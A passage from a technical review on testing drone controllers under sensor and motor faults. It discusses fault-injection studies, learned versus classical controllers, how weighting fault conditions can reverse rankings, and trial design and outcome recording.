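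Drones completed 26% of missions with accelerometer faults, 12.5% with gyroscope faults and 4% with faults in both. The violation counts don't follow this order. When both kinds of sensor froze, no drone completed its mission, yet flights averaged only 18 inner violations. When the accelerometers read zero, 67.5% of missions succeeded, with an average of 23 violations. Flights with frozen sensors ended about 9 seconds after the fault began, while those with accelerometers reading zero continued for an average of 249 seconds. Per second of flight after the fault, the frozen sensors led to about twenty times as many violations.

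Khan and colleagues flew each combination of fault and duration only once per mission, so their results can't show whether a mission would end the same way again. A combination that failed in all ten missions could still have a true completion rate of up to 26%. All the tests used the same ten missions, so the 840 flights provide little evidence about other routes. The paper once gives the number of faulty flights as 640, probably by mistake, because the completion rates in two of its tables both work out to 120 successes in 840 flights. Most importantly for a comparison, the study tested a conventional autopilot and no learned controller.

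### Why the moment of failure matters

All of these faults began 90 seconds into the mission, and a test with one fixed start time can miss bugs that appear only in other phases of flight. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found a dangerous bug in ArduPilot that appeared only at the end of a landing. If the inertial sensors failed less than 2 m above the ground, the autopilot stopped landing and tried to fly home by GPS. This is safe at normal altitude, but GPS measures height too imprecisely for such a manoeuvre near the ground, and the drone crashed.

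The landing took less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight. Taylor and colleagues calculated that a program injecting faults at random moments would need nearly ten hours to have a 98% chance of finding the bug. Their program, which injects faults around changes of flight mode, found it in one hour. In two-hour searches, it found 165 unsafe situations in ArduPilot and PX4, compared with 5 for random timing. More than half of the 165 arose during takeoff or landing, where random timing found none. They traced the unsafe situations to ten previously unknown bugs.

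These numbers come from a search for failures, so they aren't failure rates. To compare controllers, the evaluator can inject faults in every phase of flight and then weight the phases by how often faults occur in each. If a policy flies from start to goal without separate flight modes, the evaluator can treat turns, narrow gaps and the final approach as the phases. The fault should begin at a set place, such as 2 m before a gap, rather than at a set time, because a fast and a slow controller will be in different places after 90 seconds.

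### Learned controllers with bad sensor data

Neither learned nor classical controllers have consistently coped better with bad sensor data. *Learning to Fly* (Jamwal and Chebrolu, 2026) reports one of the better results for learned controllers. In simulation, two learned policies and two classical controllers had to keep a target in the centre of the camera image and at a set distance. Each controller flew 200 episodes in each of five runs. Jamwal and Chebrolu trained the policies and tuned the classical controllers without faults, then added noise to the target's measured position and distance, with a typical position error of a fifth of the image's width.

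With this noise, the learned policies stayed airborne until the time limit in about 97% of episodes and the classical controllers in 85% to 87%. Tracking scores fell by 25% to 27% for the learned policies and 37% to 39% for the classical controllers. But the classical controllers had scored higher without noise, with 99 and 102 points compared with 89 and 87 for the learned policies. If the percentages refer to those scores, all four controllers ended up with 62 to 65 points. The learned policies' clear advantage was in staying airborne. Part of that advantage may come from the design of the classical controllers, which calculate the target's motion from successive measurements. This amplifies noise, and a smoothing filter might have reduced the problem.

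Losing the target in 20% of time steps had almost no effect on any controller. Because the losses were random, most were brief, and the chance of losing five steps in a row was about 1 in 3,000. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if the camera failed for two seconds.

Jamwal and Chebrolu didn't corrupt the measurements of the drone's own speed, rotation and tilt. A policy they trained without these measurements stayed airborne in only 4.4% of episodes, compared with 97.1% for the full version. Losing the inertial sensors in flight could therefore be far more dangerous than a noisy camera.

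There is less evidence from real flights. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026) trained a policy to fly to the viewpoint of a given photograph, using only camera images and its own previous commands. It succeeded in 21 of 25 real flights, or 84% (exact 95% confidence interval 64% to 95%), even though the system dropped 30.5% of the video frames. The policy can therefore work despite such losses. However, the dropped frames were a side effect of the equipment, and there were no flights without them for comparison, so the result does not show how many of the four failures they caused.

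The drone that Bahnam and colleagues raced in Abu Dhabi also had unplanned faults. In ten recorded flights, electrical interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images. Two of these flights ended in crashes. In one, the camera failed completely. In the other, 75% of the images were corrupted, and the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image before hitting a gate. In another flight, the drone completed both laps with half its images corrupted.

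The accelerometer also gave faulty readings when hard manoeuvres and vibration exceeded its limit of 16 g. The network that won the time trial succeeded in two of four flights with the raw readings, and in all three flights after the engineers replaced the faulty readings with predictions from a model of the drone. These counts are weak evidence that the correction helped (Fisher's test, p = 0.43). A crashed flight's log is better evidence, because replaying it with the correction gave a calculated path that led into the gate the drone had actually hit.

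The racing drone's own flying caused these faults. High acceleration bent the camera cables until they touched other electronics, and it overloaded the accelerometer. A gentler controller would probably have had fewer faults. Injecting identical faults into both controllers' flights hides this difference, so the evaluator should also report how often faults arise without injection.

Conventional methods did better in other studies. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) tested drones navigating without GPS, using maps that no longer matched the ground. A conventional position estimator with a simple controller that heads for the goal succeeded in 91% of cases where the landscape had changed over time and 60% where a disaster had altered it. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 76% and 36%, respectively.

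*Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* (2026) added position noise, velocity drift and a 12-millisecond delay to a simulated small drone. A conventional controller succeeded in every trial and a learned one in 73%. The learned controller always failed at hovering, one of the five tasks, because it had not been trained to hover with noise. If the tasks counted equally, its success rate on the other four was about 91%.

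### How weights can reverse the ranking

An overall failure rate combines flights with and without faults, so it depends on how common the faults are. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) provides example data. The study simulated delivery drones on crossing routes, with a learned policy that adjusts each drone's speed to keep it at least 100 m from the others. A filter protects the policy from false satellite positions by assuming the worst case. Before the policy receives the positions of two drones, the filter moves each towards the other by up to 42 m along each axis.

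They ran 100 episodes for each setting, with about 65 drones per episode. With a good signal, the filter raised the number of near-collisions per 100 episodes from 2 to 8. With position errors of up to 15 m along each axis, it reduced the number from 19 to 2. If w is the share of episodes with such errors, the overall rate is

(1 − w) × (rate with a good signal) + w × (rate with errors).

| Share of episodes with position errors | Near-collisions per 100 episodes, no filter | With filter |
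|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| 26% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 5.0 |

The filter makes the drones safer only if position errors affect more than about 26% of episodes. Errors might be more common than that among a city's tall buildings, but probably not in open countryside. Zongo and Wei report that the filter reduces near-collisions by 90%, but this is an average over many levels of interference, and the signal is good at only one of them. The break-even point is also uncertain, because the filter's harm with a good signal could be due to chance. If near-collisions are independent, a split of 2 against 8 gives p = 0.11.

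With more than two conditions, the overall rate is the sum of wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of flights in condition i and pᵢ the failure rate in it. With nᵢ independent flights in each condition, the standard error is

√(Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ).

For a fixed total number of flights, this error is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). Suppose a fault occurs in 5% of flights and causes a crash half the time, while 2% of the other flights end in a crash. About 16% of the test flights should then include the fault, about three times the 5% that would occur naturally.

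Maintenance records may show how often receivers and motors fail, but nobody has such records for a new policy's camera faults. The report should therefore give the result for each fault separately, so that operators can apply their own weights. If the ranking of the controllers changes with those weights, the report should also state the weights at which the controllers tie.

### Many faults, few trials each

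Comparing controllers separately under each fault takes many more flights. Telling a collision rate of 20% from one of 5% takes 76 flights per controller, so comparing two controllers on each of Khan and colleagues' 84 combinations of fault and duration would take 12,768 flights. If the controllers were equally safe, about four of the 84 tests would still give a false positive at a 5% significance level.

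A plan that needs fewer trials treats the fault as part of the scenario. The evaluator randomly draws the sensor, the type of fault, its starting point and its duration, then gives both controllers the same draw. McNemar's test can then compare the controllers over all pairs. But with 200 pairs, each of the 84 combinations would come up only two or three times, so the overall result would give almost no information about any one of them. For real flights, it is more practical to choose two or three faults in advance, based on how often they occur and how much harm they could cause.

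### Recording what happened

Evaluators should record failsafe landings as a separate outcome, because counting them as crashes makes a cautious controller look dangerous, and counting them as successes rewards a controller that aborts the flight in response to slight sensor noise. They should also separate failsafe landings inside the operational volume from those outside it, and controlled landings from hard ones. Flights without an injected fault show how often the failsafe triggers unnecessarily.

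The drone's position has to come from a source that the fault doesn't affect. Khan and colleagues calculated the distance flown by adding up changes in the autopilot's estimated position, which depends on the sensors they were corrupting. Even their fault-free figures look wrong, because an average of 3.65 km in 491 seconds is about 27 km/h and the fastest drone flew at 25 km/h. One possible reason is that the sum counts every small jump in the estimate as distance flown.

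False satellite positions can make a dangerous flight look safe in the drone's own log. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), the attacked drones could still reach their destinations, so the success rate alone was not very informative. The difference between the smallest clearance the drone perceived and the true minimum was more useful.

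Indoors, Nascivera and colleagues used motion capture only to score the flights, and their policy never received the data. Outdoors, a second satellite receiver is enough for scoring if the evaluator corrupts the first one's data in software. Real jamming would affect both receivers, so a jamming test needs a tracking system on the ground.

### Faults the policy has practised

A policy can score well on a fault because it was trained on that fault. *MAVEN* (2026) shows how much this can matter, although it concerns weak motors instead of sensors. A policy trained with thrust losses of up to 50% in one motor succeeded on more than 96% of simulated courses at losses of up to 45%. At 60%, which was outside its training range, it succeeded on 31%. The larger loss is also physically harder to handle, so the lack of training may not explain the whole drop. The drone could still hover, however,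 because the weak motor could lift 35% of the drone's weight and needed to lift only 25%.

Training on likely faults is sensible, but the evaluation should also include faults that were absent from training, such as a stuck sensor for a policy trained with noise. If the network was trained on noisy images, the engineers should also be allowed to add a filter to the classical controller and tune it on the same noise.

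### A procedure worth copying

The emergency-landing study by Suhas and colleagues is a good model for fault tests, though it too concerns motor failure. They simulated landings with three control methods, none of them a neural network, with one motor at 49.6% of its normal effectiveness. A landing counted as safe only if the drone's vertical speed, horizontal speed, tilt, rotation and drift were within fixed limits when it first touched the ground.

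In the first stage, all three methods flew the same 30 random seeds for each weak motor. The table shows the safe landings out of 30.

| Weak motor | Least squares | Search | Tuned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 19 | 28 | 29 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 23 |

If every motor is equally likely to fail, the tuned search is better overall, with 85 safe landings against 75 for least squares. If motor 2 accounts for more than about 31% of failures, instead of an equal 25%, least squares is better. Suhas and colleagues combined the two methods, using least squares when motor 2 failed and the tuned search when any other motor failed.

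This combination landed safely in 112 of 120 first-stage flights. That figure wasn't presented as a test result, because the same flights had been used to choose the methods. The design was then frozen and flown in 120 trials with new seeds, of which 117 ended safely. In a separate set of 120 trials in random order, 115 did. A later variant, which was disclosed but not adopted, managed only 113.

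The new seeds guard against choosing a method that did well by chance, but the trials still use the same simulator and the same fault. The software also received data on which motor was weak and how strong it was, which a real drone would have to determine in flight. Least squares landed safely in all 30 trials of the first stage, but it failed in all 30 when Suhas and colleagues made the simulated drone 10% heavier and weakened motor 2.
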